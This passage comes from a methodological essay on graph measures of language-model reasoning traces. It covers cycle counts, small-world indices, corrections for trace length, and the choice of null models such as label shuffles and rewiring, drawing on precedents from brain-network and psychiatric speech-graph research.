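| Pens trace | 1 | 2 |
| Pens trace without the check (steps 5 and 6) | 0 | 1 |
| A B A C D C E C | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the code detects a cycle in a trace that goes straight from the question to the answer. If the study had run this code on paths with duplicates, its headline shares would include traces that merely had two similar lines in a row. There is some reason to doubt that the study did this, because only 4–7% of the base model's graphs on MATH500 had a cycle. That would be surprisingly low if every pair of consecutive lines in the same cluster counted as a cycle.

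N also differs between the text and the code. In the text, it counts all 200 clusters, including those the trace never visits, while in the code it counts only clusters that have an edge. The code must be closer to what the team intended, because the formula fails for short traces when N is 200. The seven-step example then has a mean degree of 0.06, whose logarithm is negative, and S is about −1,300.

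However, the code can't be exactly what produced the results, because it uses Python's mathematics library without importing it. It would also stop with an error on any trace that ends in a cluster the trace had not visited before, including the seven-step example. Looking up the last cluster's outgoing edges adds an entry to a table while the program is still looping over that table. These faults are easy to fix and unremarkable in a sketch, but they mean that neither the text nor the appendix shows for certain how the team counted cycles. That would have to be checked in the full code that accompanies the paper.

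*The Shape of Reasoning* defines its loop count as revisits to the first repeated node, as the code does, so its counts are not comparable with counts that use the text's definition. The code's definition also gives the opening of the trace more influence. If a model returns once to the problem statement near the beginning and later revisits another cluster twenty times, the count is one under the code's definition and twenty under the text's.

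### What reversing or reordering a trace changes

Reversing the seven-step path to F, E, D, A, C, B, A, with each step kept in the same cluster, doesn't change the cycle count, the diameter or S, as the text defines them. Every arrow reverses, but the route from F to B is as long as the route from B to F was, because the distance between two cluster centres doesn't depend on direction. The longest route is still 5 and the average is still 2.22. The triangles and the number of visits to each cluster also stay the same.

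This is true of every trace. The pens trace would get the same scores if it began with the conclusion that the change is £2 and ended by restating the question. A model that wrote the steps in that order would have different hidden states and so might visit different clusters, but any resulting difference in the scores would come from the clustering. The three indices do not measure whether a trace moves towards the answer or away from it. The code's cycle count can change on reversal, but only because the first repeated cluster may be a different one. For the path A B A C D C E C, it gives 1 forwards and 2 backwards.

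Reordering steps can also leave the graph unchanged. For example, A could be a restatement of the problem, B and C steps in an unsound method, D and E steps in a sound one, and F the conclusion. A model might follow the path A B C A D E A F, trying the unsound method first, then returning to the problem and finishing with the sound one. Another might follow A D E A B C A F, abandoning the sound method for the unsound one. Both paths contain the same seven transitions, so they produce the same graph, with the same diameter and S. Both visit A three times, so their cycle counts match too.

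Repeating a transition also leaves the graph unchanged, because the edges record only whether a move occurred. If the model in the seven-step example cycles through A, B and C 100 times before moving on to D, the graph's diameter is still 5 and its S still 1.36. Only the cycle count rises, from 1 to 100, whether or not each round corrects a different mistake.

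## Allowing for trace length and graph density

Reasoning models tend to write longer traces than base models, which gives them more chances to return to a cluster. Some of their extra cycles would therefore appear even if their steps fell into clusters at random.

### How many cycles length alone produces

Suppose that each step falls at random into one of K = 200 clusters. The second step misses the first step's cluster with probability 199/200, the third misses both earlier clusters with probability 198/200, and so on. The chance that a trace of T steps contains at least one revisit is therefore

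$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{K}\right)\approx 1-e^{-T(T-1)/2K}.$$

This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share a birthday. The probability climbs quickly because every pair of steps is a chance for a match, and 8 steps form 28 pairs while 60 steps form 1,770. The last column leaves out immediate repeats, as the hidden-state study's definition of a cycle does:

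| Steps | Chance of any revisit | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 10% |
| 17 | 50% | 46% |
| 60 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The number of revisits also grows. With 300 random steps, the average cluster gets 1.5 visits, but some get many more by chance. On average, 3.7 clusters get at least five visits, 0.9 get at least six, and 0.2 get at least seven. The busiest cluster therefore gets a little under six visits on average, or roughly five revisits. The distilled model in the hidden-state study has about the same average cycle count.

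These figures are only an illustration, because real steps don't fall into clusters at random. Some clusters contain more steps than others, which makes revisits more likely. If half of all steps fell into just 20 of the 200 clusters, the chance that any two steps matched would rise from 0.5% to 1.4%. But a solution usually moves from setting up a problem to finishing it, and if the clusters followed this progress, there would be fewer revisits.

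In the example about Joy's reading speed on the poster by Minegishi and colleagues, the base model's answer has five lines and the reasoning model's has nine. With random steps, the chance of a cycle would be 3% in the five-line answer and 13% in the nine-line one, so less than twice the length gives more than four times the chance. Many real traces are much longer. The GPQA traces that Banfi and colleagues parsed averaged about 62 steps.

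The calculation also works backwards. The next table shows how many random steps would produce each share of graphs with cycles that Minegishi and colleagues reported for the 32-billion pair, if every trace had the same length:

| Questions | Distilled model's share | Random steps needed | Base model's share | Random steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61% | 21 | 13% | 9 |
| MATH500 | 75% | 25 | 6% | 6–7 |
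| AIME 2024 | 93% | 33 | 33% | 14 |

All of these lengths are plausible, and a reasoning model could easily exceed 33 lines on an AIME problem. Length could therefore account for the whole gap between the two models. If the distilled model's traces are much longer than the lengths in the table, they contain cycles less often than random steps would. Length explains the base model's figures less well, because that model would have to write fewer lines on MATH500 than on the easier GSM8K questions. Something besides length, such as how the clusters divide up each set of questions, probably affects the results.

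Length may also explain why cycles increase on harder questions. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), four models solved grid puzzles at several levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V3.2 used about 7,700 tokens per puzzle at the easiest level and 36,800 at the hardest, and GPT-5 used 4,200 and 19,900. If traces for competition problems grow like this, they will contain more cycles even if the model does not reconsider its work more often.

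### Fitting clusters separately for each model

Fitting 200 clusters to each model separately can widen the gap. K-means tends to place more centres where there are more steps, so if researchers pool two models' steps before clustering, the model that writes more will usually get more of the clusters. This offsets some of its extra chances to return to an earlier cluster. Separate fitting removes this offset.

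For example, a model that answered the 30 AIME questions in six steps each would produce 180 steps for 200 clusters. Every step could have its own cluster, so no trace would have a cycle. A model that wrote 60 steps per answer would produce 1,800 steps, an average of nine per cluster, and many steps would have to share a cluster. If the clusters followed the topics of the questions, the steps that shared a cluster would mostly come from the same trace.

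Minegishi and colleagues describe clustering one model's steps at a time, so they probably fitted separate clusters for each model. They had little choice when comparing model sizes, because K-means can't combine vectors of different widths. But a distilled model and its base model have vectors of the same width, so a researcher could fit one set of clusters to an equal number of steps from each. Each cluster might then contain steps mostly from one model, which would be easy to check and useful to know.

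### Why dividing by a random graph doesn't remove the effect of size

Van Wijk and colleagues showed that dividing by random-graph values, which is meant to correct the small-world index for size, can make the index depend more on size.

They count two networks as having the same topology if the same rule generated both with the same settings, apart from the number of nodes N and the mean degree k. One of their test cases was the Watts–Strogatz network with k = 10 and a rewiring probability p of 0.1, so that a tenth of the edges are random shortcuts. Its clustering is approximately

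$$C \approx \frac{3(k-2)}{4(k-1)}(1-p)^3 .$$

The fraction is the clustering of the original ring, here 24/36 or 0.67. The second factor accounts for rewiring, because a triangle usually survives only if all three of its edges stay in place. Their product is 0.67 × 0.729 = 0.49. N doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger network of this kind has the same clustering.

A random graph is different, because its clustering equals its density, k/(N − 1). Doubling the number of nodes while keeping ten neighbours each halves that value, and so doubles the normalised clustering:

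| Nodes N | Mean degree k | Density | C | Random-graph C | Normalised C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.101 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.050 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.202 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.101 | 5.2 |

The raw clustering barely changes across the four rows, while the normalised value varies almost fourfold. The first and last rows show why fixing the density helps. Size affects path length less in these networks, because a few shortcuts bring it close to the random value at any size. The small-world index therefore depends on size mainly through clustering, and grows roughly in proportion to N.

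Real data can show a similar pattern. Van Wijk and colleagues took a map of human brain connections with 998 regions and merged the regions into 66. The small-world index fell from 7.84 to 1.84, although both versions described the same five people. The researchers simulated small-world networks of both sizes and found that size alone could not explain the gap. But the two versions needed different rewiring probabilities, 0.27 and 0.13, so they doubted that one model could serve as the baseline for both.

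Mean degree can confound comparisons between networks even when N is fixed. In another experiment, van Wijk and colleagues had 20 people grip an object with the left hand, the right hand or both while sensors recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Clustering and path length differed clearly between the tasks, but mean degree differed along with them, so the researchers could not separate an effect of the task on the network's layout from an effect of having more edges.

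### Size effects in succession graphs

In a succession graph, the number of nodes (N) and the mean degree (k) both depend on the length of the trace. If steps were assigned at random to 200 clusters, a 60-step trace would visit about 52 of them, and its graph would have a mean degree of 2.3. A 300-step trace would visit about 156, and the mean degree would be 3.8. Van Wijk and colleagues found that several measures stabilise above about 200 nodes or 25 neighbours per node, but succession graphs with 200 clusters will rarely reach either figure.

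The exact numbers for Watts–Strogatz networks don't apply to traces, because a trace is a path with occasional returns and may have no shortcuts. If it never returns to an earlier node, its average path length is (T + 1)/3 edges, which grows linearly with T, while the random-graph value grows only with the logarithm of N. Normalised path length can therefore grow a lot with trace length, although it is fairly stable in van Wijk and colleagues' small-world networks.

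The seven-step path A B C A D E F can illustrate this. One way to extend it to 70 steps is to keep moving to new clusters without returning again. Another is to repeat the same pattern ten times, with six new clusters each time, so that the model makes a three-move return once every seven steps. All edges have length 1:

| Trace | Cycle count | Diameter | Normalised C | Normalised L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
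| 7 steps, one return | 1 | 5 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 70 steps, one return | 1 | 68 | 1.17 | 3.82 | 0.31 |
| 70 steps, ten returns | 1 | 41 | 9.49 | 2.91 | 3.26 |

Lengthening the trace lowers S if the number of returns stays the same and raises it if the rate of returns stays the same. No single correction based on length can be right for both cases. Van Wijk and colleagues' main difficulty arises here too, because the size of the correction depends on the network structure that the researcher is trying to determine.

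The cycle count stays at one throughout, even with ten returns, because each return goes to a different cluster. The diameter increases in both longer traces, but more in the one with fewer returns.

Lacy and Robinson's warning about sparse brain networks applies less well to succession graphs. In their simulations, clustering fell rapidly once the mean degree dropped below about five and the network began to fragment. Succession graphs often have a mean degree of two or three, but they don't fragment, because the trace links each step to the next.

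### Speech graphs in psychiatry

Researchers in psychiatry build graphs from speech by joining successive words, which is a closer precedent than brain networks. In *Speech Graphs Provide a Quantitative Measure of Thought Disorder in Psychosis*, Mota, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) asked 24 people to describe a recent dream. Eight had schizophrenia, eight were manic and eight had no diagnosis. Each grammatical element, such as a subject or a verb, became a node, and an edge joined each element to the next. When a speaker repeated "I", the path returned to the same node, just as a trace returns to a cluster.

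The manic patients' graphs had more nodes, more edges and more loops than those of the patients with schizophrenia. But the manic patients had also said far more words, so the team divided every measure by the number of words in the report. Several differences disappeared, while diameter and average path length, which had been similar in all three groups, were now significantly smaller in the manic group.

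Division could easily create that result. If two reports both have a diameter of 10, but one has 50 words and the other 150, dividing gives 0.20 and 0.07. The longer report seems more compact only because its speaker said more. Dividing by length is fair for a measure that grows in proportion to length, but few graph measures do, and even the number of distinct nodes doesn't. If each step lands at random in one of 200 clusters, a 60-step trace visits about 0.87 distinct clusters per step and a 300-step trace about 0.52, so dividing by the number of steps would make the shorter trace look more varied. The patients with schizophrenia, who spoke less, likewise had more nodes per word.

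Two years later, the same group's *Graph analysis of dream reports is especially informative about psychosis* (Mota, Furtado and colleagues, 2014) used a better method on a larger sample. Sixty people described a dream and what they had done just before it. Most graph measures correlated strongly with word count, so the team drew one graph for words 1 to 30, another for words 2 to 31, and so on to the end of the report, then averaged the results. They did the same with windows of 10 and 20 words. For each window size, every graph covered the same number of words, however long the report was.

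The main finding held at all three window sizes. The graphs of people with schizophrenia had fewer edges and smaller connected components (groups of words that the path links together), which is good evidence that their speech differs in structure as well as in quantity. But the result for diameter changed direction. The study that divided by word count found larger diameters in the schizophrenia group than in the manic group. The study that used 20-word windows found smaller diameters in the schizophrenia group than in people with bipolar disorder when they described waking events. This makes the diameter result hard to interpret, though the length correction may not be the only cause of the change, because the samples, the nodes and the type of report also differed between the two studies.

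In the 2014 data, diameter, average path length, density and clustering had no significant linear correlation with word count, which is evidence against assuming that every index grows with length. Speech often reuses words such as "the" and "and", which create shortcuts across the graph and keep its diameter down. A reasoning trace might have an equivalent if many steps fall into a few common clusters, such as one for short calculations. A scatter plot of each index against the number of steps would show whether a model's diameters and other indices grow with length.

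Limiting speaking time is another way to control length. Mota, Copelli and Ribeiro (2017), in *Thought disorder measured as random speech structure classifies negative symptoms*, stopped every report at 30 seconds and prompted people who finished early to continue. People speak at different speeds, so the word counts still varied. The team combined several graph measures into three versions of a "disorganization index", which correlated with the number of words at −0.67, −0.84 and −0.96. The last version, based on dream reports alone, was almost an inverse word count. Cutting off language models after a fixed number of tokens would leave a similar problem, because a model that writes short lines would still produce more steps.

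### Corrections and their costs

Adding the number of steps to a regression alongside the graph index keeps all the data. But in the random illustration, the chance of a cycle rises from 3% at five steps to 93% at 33, then hardly changes. A regression that assumes a straight line would fit this badly, and the index's coefficient would still include some of the effect of length. A flexible curve is safer, but no curve helps much if one model's longest traces are shorter than the other's shortest, because the comparison then depends on the curve's assumed shape between the two ranges, where there are no traces.

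Comparing only traces of similar length avoids assumptions about how graph measures change with length. But the distilled model's shortest traces probably come from its easiest questions, while the base model's longest might come from questions on which it got stuck. Matching on both length and question would be fairer, though it could discard most of the data. Matching on both works best within one model, where a researcher can generate many answers to each question and compare right and wrong ones with about the same number of steps.

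Windows give every trace the same number of steps per graph, and they suit succession graphs well because a trace is already in order. A window can only detect returns that fit inside it. In the pens trace, the model multiplies or divides at step 3 and again at step 6, so a window needs at least four steps to include both. One of the four four-step windows contains this return, and two of the three five-step windows do. A 30-step window would not detect a model going back to its original plan after 200 steps. Short windows therefore measure local rechecking, and a study that uses them should also try longer ones. Overlapping windows from the same trace share most of their steps, so the sample size is still the number of traces.

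Using a sliding window to match graphs for length also leaves some questions unanswered. The review *The Language of Dreams* describes a study of 133 reports from 20 people woken during two stages of sleep. Reports of dreams from REM sleep were longer and more connected. The researchers used windows to allow for length, but found no difference between the two stages when they compared the reports with random graphs.

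Fixed density works well for the networks in van Wijk and colleagues' simulations, but it is hard to apply to a trace. A path that visits N clusters and never returns has a density of 2/N. Two such paths of different lengths can't have the same density unless the researcher removes edges, which breaks the path, or changes the clusters, which changes the nodes. Removing rare transitions would be especially harmful because it could delete the only step where a model abandons a bad method.

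It is also possible to build the correction into the index. Berdoz and colleagues draw graphs of claims joined by deductions and compute an efficiency score,

$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|},$$

where |V| is the number of claims in the trace, H measures how widely the flow of reasoning spreads over them, and |C*| is the smallest number of claims that specifies the solution. The score is 0 if the flow spreads evenly over every claim, however many there are, and 1 if it is as concentrated as the smallest set would allow.

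Across three models, the score had almost no correlation with token count (−0.05) but correlated at 0.33 with the share of claims that were correct, as a researcher would want from a measure of quality rather than length. Berdoz and colleagues also describe the score as independent of size, which is a slight overstatement because it correlated at −0.33 with the number of claims. Dividing by a function of size may not remove the effect of size, so it is worth checking the correlation afterwards, as they did.

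Each correction fails in a different way, so a result that holds under two of them is stronger evidence than a result that holds under only one. Van Wijk and colleagues similarly suggest analysing brain networks both with and without a fixed degree. If a gap in cycles appeared both in 30-step windows and among whole traces of equal length, it would be much harder to attribute to length than the gap in the raw data.

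### When length is part of the reasoning

Some corrections remove meaningful differences. Speaking very little is a symptom of schizophrenia, so a measure that corrects for how much patients say leaves out part of the illness. In 2017, Mota and colleagues limited reports by time partly so they could use differences in the amount of speech. Van Wijk and colleagues make a similar point about the brain, where a difference in overall connectivity may be an important result and not just a nuisance.

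Whether to control for the length of reasoning traces depends on why one trace is longer than another. If a model puts each equation on its own line or restates the question three times, a researcher learns little about its reasoning from the extra steps, so it makes sense to remove their effect. If the model checked its work, the check produces both the extra length and the cycle in the graph. The pens trace has seven steps with the check and five without. Comparing it only with other seven-step traces tests whether two steps of checking are better than two steps of something else, such as a fuller explanation, rather than whether the check was worth adding.

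In Berdoz and colleagues' puzzles, longer traces had more verification claims relative to claims in the solution (this ratio had a correlation of 0.53 with token count), so controlling for length would remove some of the variation in checking. Similarly, in the budget-forcing experiment on s1, adding "Wait" makes the trace longer and sometimes leads the model to correct an answer. An analysis that held length constant could miss the benefit of those additional steps.

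The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. If cycles are used to choose among several answers, they have to help identify the correct one among traces of equal length, since the steps in each trace can already be counted. Deciding whether to let a model keep checking requires knowing the total effect of checking, including the effect of writing more. That effect is hard to estimate from observational data because hard questions also make traces longer. A better test would randomly assign the same model to stop or continue on the same question and compare the accuracy of the two groups, without adjusting for length, because the experiment itself changes it.

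## Choosing a null model

If 60 steps fall into 200 clusters at random, the trace almost certainly contains a cycle, so a cycle in a real 60-step trace is unsurprising. This comparison uses a null model, which generates data by keeping some features of the real data and randomising the rest. Random placement keeps only the numbers of steps and clusters. A null model that also kept how often each cluster occurs would provide a different baseline, so the same trace could look unusual against one baseline but not the other.

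*Odor Pleasantness Modulates Functional Connectivity in the Olfactory Hedonic Processing Network*, a study of the brain's response to smells, uses the usual procedure. The researchers rewired each brain network 500 times without changing how many neighbours each node had, then recomputed their measures on the rewired networks. If the real value is typical of the rewired networks, the features that the rewiring kept are enough to explain it. If the real value is far outside their range, something else contributed, but the test doesn't identify what.

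A study may need a different null model for each hypothesis it tests. *Longitudinal functional brain network reconfiguration in healthy aging* needed two. It shuffled the order of its time points to test whether brain networks change smoothly, and rewired the edges within each time point to test whether regions have distinct roles.

It is easy to choose a null that is too weak. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* argues that many neuroscience analyses test speculative new models against weak nulls, whereas science progresses by testing them against strong rivals. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* adds that null data must resemble the original data in some meaningful way. Showing that a language model does not join clusters at random is a weak result, because nobody thinks that it does.

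### The Erdős–Rényi formula

The random graph in the small-world formula is an Erdős–Rényi graph, whose edges connect randomly chosen pairs of nodes. Minegishi and colleagues use no other baseline and report no shuffled or simulated traces.

A succession graph differs from an Erdős–Rényi graph even when its steps come in random order, partly because a succession graph is always connected. The seven-step path A B C A D E F has six clusters and six edges. Of the 5,005 ways to place six edges among six nodes, only 3,660 give a connected graph, so 27% of the comparison graphs are disconnected. For a longer trace with 52 clusters and a mean degree of 2.3, about a tenth of the nodes in the Erdős–Rényi graph have no neighbours.

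The path-length formula, ln N / ln k, also needs a large and well-connected graph. *Graph theoretical analysis of resting magnetoencephalographic functional connectivity networks* relays the condition that Watts and Strogatz set for small-world analysis:

$$N \gg k \gg \ln N \gg 1.$$

Requiring k to be much larger than ln N ensures that the random graph is connected. A trace that rarely returns to a cluster has a mean degree of about 2, and ln N exceeds 2 once there are eight clusters. With 300 random steps and 200 clusters, k is about 3.8 and ln N about 5, so even a long trace fails the condition.

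For the seven-step path, the formula gives an average path length of 2.58 for a random graph. That is longer than any connected graph of six nodes can have if edge direction is ignored. The maximum is 2.33, when the nodes form a straight line.

The clustering baseline is also too high, which may surprise critics of the hidden-state study. A triangle in a succession graph requires the trace to return to a cluster, and most clusters in a short random trace occur only once. Sixty random steps over 200 clusters produce about 0.5 triangles on average, while an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same 52 nodes and 59 edges has about 1.8. Steps in random order would therefore score well below 1 on normalised clustering, so the usual small-world cut-off of 1 means little for traces. The distilled model's average S of 0.24 on AIME 2024 is far below that cut-off, but it might still be higher than shuffled versions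 of the same traces would give.

### Rewiring that keeps each node's neighbours

Degree-preserving rewiring is the most common alternative. The algorithm picks two edges, such as A–B and D–E, and swaps their ends to make A–E and D–B. After many swaps, each node has as many neighbours as before, but the connections are otherwise random. Keeping the number of neighbours fixed matters because a node with many neighbours has many chances to be part of a triangle.

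The seven-step graph is small enough to list every possible result. Including the original, there are 36 graphs in which each cluster keeps its number of neighbours. All are connected, and each is a loop through A with a tail that ends at F. The loop has three clusters in 12 of the graphs, four in another 12 and five in the remaining 12. So a third of the graphs contain a triangle, and those have the same shape as the original.

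If we ignore edge direction when measuring paths, S for this trace is 1.46 with the Erdős–Rényi formula as the baseline and 2.77 with the average of the 36 rewired graphs. One in three of the rewired graphs would score as high as 2.77, so the larger value is not stronger evidence of small-world structure. Because S is a ratio to an average, we also need the spread around that average to tell whether a value is unusual.

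Rewiring alters the finished graph and ignores the path that produced it. For longer traces, it can therefore create graphs that no single path of the same length could produce.

### Lattices as a second reference

Other measures compare clustering with a lattice, the unrewired ring from which the Watts–Strogatz model starts. One of them, omega, is

$$\omega = \frac{L_{\text{rand}}}{L} - \frac{C}{C_{\text{latt}}}.$$

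The small-world coefficient ω is near zero for a small-world network, because paths are about as short as in a random graph and clustering is about as high as in a lattice. Positive values indicate a more random network, and negative values a more lattice-like one.

Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2015), in *Small-World Propensity in Weighted, Real-World Networks*, the preprint of their 2016 paper, place each quantity on a scale between the two references:

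$$\Delta_C = \frac{C_{\text{latt}}-C}{C_{\text{latt}}-C_{\text{rand}}},\qquad \Delta_L = \frac{L-L_{\text{rand}}}{L_{\text{latt}}-L_{\text{rand}}},\qquad \phi = 1-\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_C^2+\Delta_L^2}{2}}.$$

The small-world propensity, φ, is 1 when a network has the clustering of the lattice and the path length of the random graph. Measuring against both references removes much of the bias from network size. In the Watts–Strogatz network that van Wijk and colleagues used as a test case, going from 100 to 1,000 nodes raises the ratio of the network's clustering to a random graph's from 4.8 to 49, but only lowers Δ_C from 0.32 to 0.28.

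The second reference can also change whether a real network counts as a small world. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is the textbook example of a small world in biology, but it had the lowest propensity of the five brain and neuronal networks that Muldoon and colleagues examined, just under their reference value of 0.6. Its clustering was far below a lattice's, although its paths were nearly as short as a random graph's. Muldoon and colleagues chose 0.6 for convenience and recommend φ for comparing networks, so the worm's rank matters more than whether it falls above or below 0.6.

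These measures suit dense brain networks better than sparse traces. The lattice for the seven-step path is a ring of six clusters with two neighbours each, which has no triangles, so C_latt is zero and omega is undefined. Δ_C reduces to C / C_rand, so each extra triangle lowers the propensity when it should raise it. The problem eases as a trace makes more returns and its mean degree rises towards 4, but the traces that return least either drop out of the comparison or get misleading scores.

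### Nulls for correlation data

Similarity graphs need a different correction, because correlations create triangles of their own. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, tested how much the correction matters. They compared 28 young survivors of leukaemia with 31 healthy controls. For each group, they built a network of 90 brain regions by joining regions whose volumes rose and fell together from person to person. They then normalised the results in three ways:

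- Rewiring the finished network, which keeps each region's number of neighbours but removes the triangles that correlation creates.
- Generating random covariance tables with the same statistical distribution as the real one, which keeps those triangles.
- Shuffling each person's regional volumes and building the network again from the shuffled data.

The healthy network qualified as a small world under all three, but its index was below 1.2 with the second null and significantly different between any two of them. The choice also affected whether the groups differed:

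| Comparison networks | p-value for clustering | p-value for small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Matched covariance | 0.151 | 0.076 |
| Shuffled volumes | 0.371 | 0.247 |
| None (raw clustering) | 0.164 | – |

The group difference in clustering was significant only when clustering was divided by its value in rewired networks, so a study that used only that null would have reported a significant difference. Hosseini and Kesler also report that the direction of a group difference can depend on the null. When they kept 30–38% of possible connections, normalised path length was greater in controls than in survivors if they used rewired networks, but the order reversed with either of the other two nulls. None of these differences was close to significant, so the reversal may be noise. The evidence that the choice of null changes an effect's size and significance is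 much stronger than the evidence that it changes the direction.

They conclude that no available null is a gold standard. Shuffling the volumes and repeating the whole construction, which seems the most natural choice, produced correlations with a different distribution from those in the real data, and that distribution affects how many triangles to expect. Succession graphs don't have this problem, and repeating the construction on shuffled input suits them well because their input is just a list of cluster labels.

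### Surrogates for an ordered path

Physicists have long built graphs from sequences. *Complex network approaches to nonlinear time series analysis* (Zou, Donner and colleagues, 2019) reviews several methods, including transition networks. A transition network has discrete states as its nodes and links them according to the probability of moving from one to another (*Characterizing stochastic time series with ordinal networks*, 2019). A succession graph is a transition network that records only whether each move occurred.

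Zou and colleagues note that the diameter of one kind of transition network, whose states are ordinal patterns such as "low, high, middle" for three successive values, performs about as well as the Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of how quickly a chaotic system becomes unpredictable. A graph's diameter can therefore carry information about the process behind it. But physicists can check such a measure on systems whose equations they know, and ordinal patterns have the same meaning in every series, whereas reasoning traces have neither known equations nor states with a fixed meaning.

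Ordinal patterns also show why null graphs should be built the same way as the graphs from the data. Successive patterns overlap, so three rising values can't be followed by a pattern that starts with a fall. A series of random numbers therefore produces a network with many missing edges, and comparing it with an Erdős–Rényi graph would show structure that comes entirely from the method.

The usual remedy is surrogate data, artificial series that share chosen properties with the original. *Surrogate-assisted network analysis of nonlinear time series* (2016) uses them to judge networks built from numerical measurements, and also checks the surrogates for unwanted correlations. Some surrogate methods alter the waves that make up a signal, which is impossible with cluster labels because cluster 15 is not a larger quantity than cluster 14. Shuffling works with labels because it only changes their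 order. In *Response inhibition in premotor cortex corresponds to a complex reshuffle*, the researchers randomly permuted each recording of brain activity, which kept its length and distribution of values but broke its relationship with the other recordings.

### Shuffling the seven-step path

For a trace, the equivalent is to shuffle the cluster labels and rebuild the graph. The result has the same number of steps and the same number of visits to each cluster, in random order. The path A B C A D E F has two As and five labels that occur once, so its shape depends only on where the As land. Two As can occupy seven positions in 21 ways:

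| Moves between the two As | Placements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Immediate repeat, no cycle |
| 2 | 5 | Cycle, no triangle |
| 3 | 4 | Cycle and triangle |
| 4 | 3 | Cycle, no triangle |
| 5 | 2 | Cycle, no triangle |
| 6 | 1 | Cycle, no triangle |

A cycle occurs in 15 of the 21 placements (71%) and a triangle in 4 (19%). All four placements with a triangle have at least as much clustering as the real trace, so the real trace's clustering has a p-value of 0.19, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The real trace's diameter is also typical. If each edge has length 1, the diameter is 5 in the real trace and in 71% of the placements, and 4 in the rest.

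The three baselines give very different impressions of the same clustering coefficient, 0.467:

| Baseline | Average clustering | Real value divided by average | Share with at least as much clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi formula | 0.40 | 1.2 | The formula gives none |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 0.16 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Label shuffle | 0.10 | 4.9 | 19% |

The real clustering is almost five times the shuffled average, but shuffled traces still reach that value fairly often, because the average combines many zeros with a few large values. A seven-step trace could hardly have given a different result. We would need a longer trace, or many short ones, to show that returns after exactly three moves happen more often than by chance.

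### Why a shuffle can't test the cycle count

Suppose that a cluster occurs m times in a trace of T steps. Each occurrence after the first is a return unless the step just before it is in the same cluster. After a shuffle, the expected number of returns is

$$R = (m-1)\left(1-\frac{m}{T}\right).$$

The first factor is the largest possible number of returns, and the second is the share that remains after excluding immediate repeats. For the two As, R is 1 × 5/7 = 0.71, which matches the 15 placements out of 21. For a cluster that occurs six times in 300 steps, R is 4.9 out of a possible 5. Almost any order of the steps gives nearly the same count, so the count depends almost entirely on how often the cluster occurs.

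Real traces can differ from shuffled ones if similar steps bunch together. A cluster that occurs 30 times in three blocks of ten has two returns, but shuffling a 300-step trace that contains it would produce about 26 on average. The real trace would then have far fewer cycles than expected by chance, because calculations tend to follow calculations. A fairer shuffle first merges each block into one step and then allows only orders without immediate repeats, but it can't change the cycle count, which always equals the number of visits to the most visited cluster minus one.

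The cycle count therefore requires no graph. Once a researcher has merged the blocks, counting the labels gives the same answer. Similarly, the share of traces with at least one cycle is the share in which some label occurs more than once. It may still be useful to know how often a model goes back to checking, but these numbers contain no information about how the steps are arranged, which is what researchers usually draw a graph to show.

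### Keeping more of the order

Clustering and diameter do depend on order, but a full shuffle is a weak null for them because it can put the conclusion first and the restatement of the question last. Real traces could have unusual diameters by comparison simply because solutions move from setting up a problem to finishing it. Shuffling only within each tenth of a trace would keep that broad progression while randomising the order of nearby steps.

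A stronger null model uses traces simulated from transition rates. The researcher counts how often each cluster follows each other cluster across many traces, converts the counts to probabilities, and generates new paths of the same length one step at a time. The simulation preserves tendencies such as usually calculating after restating, but each step depends only on the one before it. A real model might abandon a method only after its third failure, a pattern the simulation could reproduce only by chance.

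The rates must come from many traces, because a simulation based on one trace largely reproduces it. In the trace A B C A D E F, half of the moves from A go to B and half to D, B always leads to C, and C always leads back to A, so a simulation that starts at A completes the triangle half of the time. A null that kept every move of the original exactly would be useless, because it would produce the same graph each time. The simulation can therefore show that a trace makes unusual moves for its model, but a succession graph can reveal longer memory only where that memory affects which moves occur.

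Pooling across questions creates a problem when clusters partly reflect topic. A path simulated from all the AIME problems could move from the clusters of a geometry question into those of a probability question and then be unlikely to return. Real traces stay on one question, so they would seem to return to earlier clusters unusually often. Sampling many answers to the same question and pooling only those avoids this problem.

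The most demanding comparison uses real traces from other problems. Suppose a 120-step trace about a triangle has a diameter of 30. If the same model's 120-step traces about trains and dice also usually have diameters of about 30, the diameter reflects how the model writes at that length. Comparison traces should be complete, because the first 120 steps of a longer trace may contain no conclusion. A set of 30 problems will yield few traces of closely matching length, so this null model needs a larger set.

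| Null model | Features kept | Claim that an unusual result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi graph | Number of clusters and average number of neighbours | The edges are not placed at random, which is true of any path |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each cluster's number of neighbours | The layout differs from what those numbers alone would produce |
| Lattice and random graph together | Number of nodes and density | The graph lies nearer to one reference than the other (a description, not a test) |
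| Matched covariance, for similarity graphs | The triangles that correlation creates | The network has structure beyond those triangles |
| Label shuffle | Length and visits to each cluster | The order of the steps affects the graph |
| Simulation from pooled rates | Length and the model's usual next moves | The trace departs from the model's step-by-step habits |
| Another problem's trace | Length, style and realistic order | The graph reflects something about this problem or attempt |

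### Applying the nulls to a comparison between models

Repeating the whole comparison on shuffled traces would test the gap in clustering between distilled and base models. If the distilled model's shuffled traces still have much more clustering than the base model's, length and the frequency of each cluster are enough to produce a gap. If the gap nearly disappears, the order of the steps is responsible for most of it. Repeating the comparison on simulated traces, with one set of transition rates for both models, would test whether the models move between clusters in the same way.

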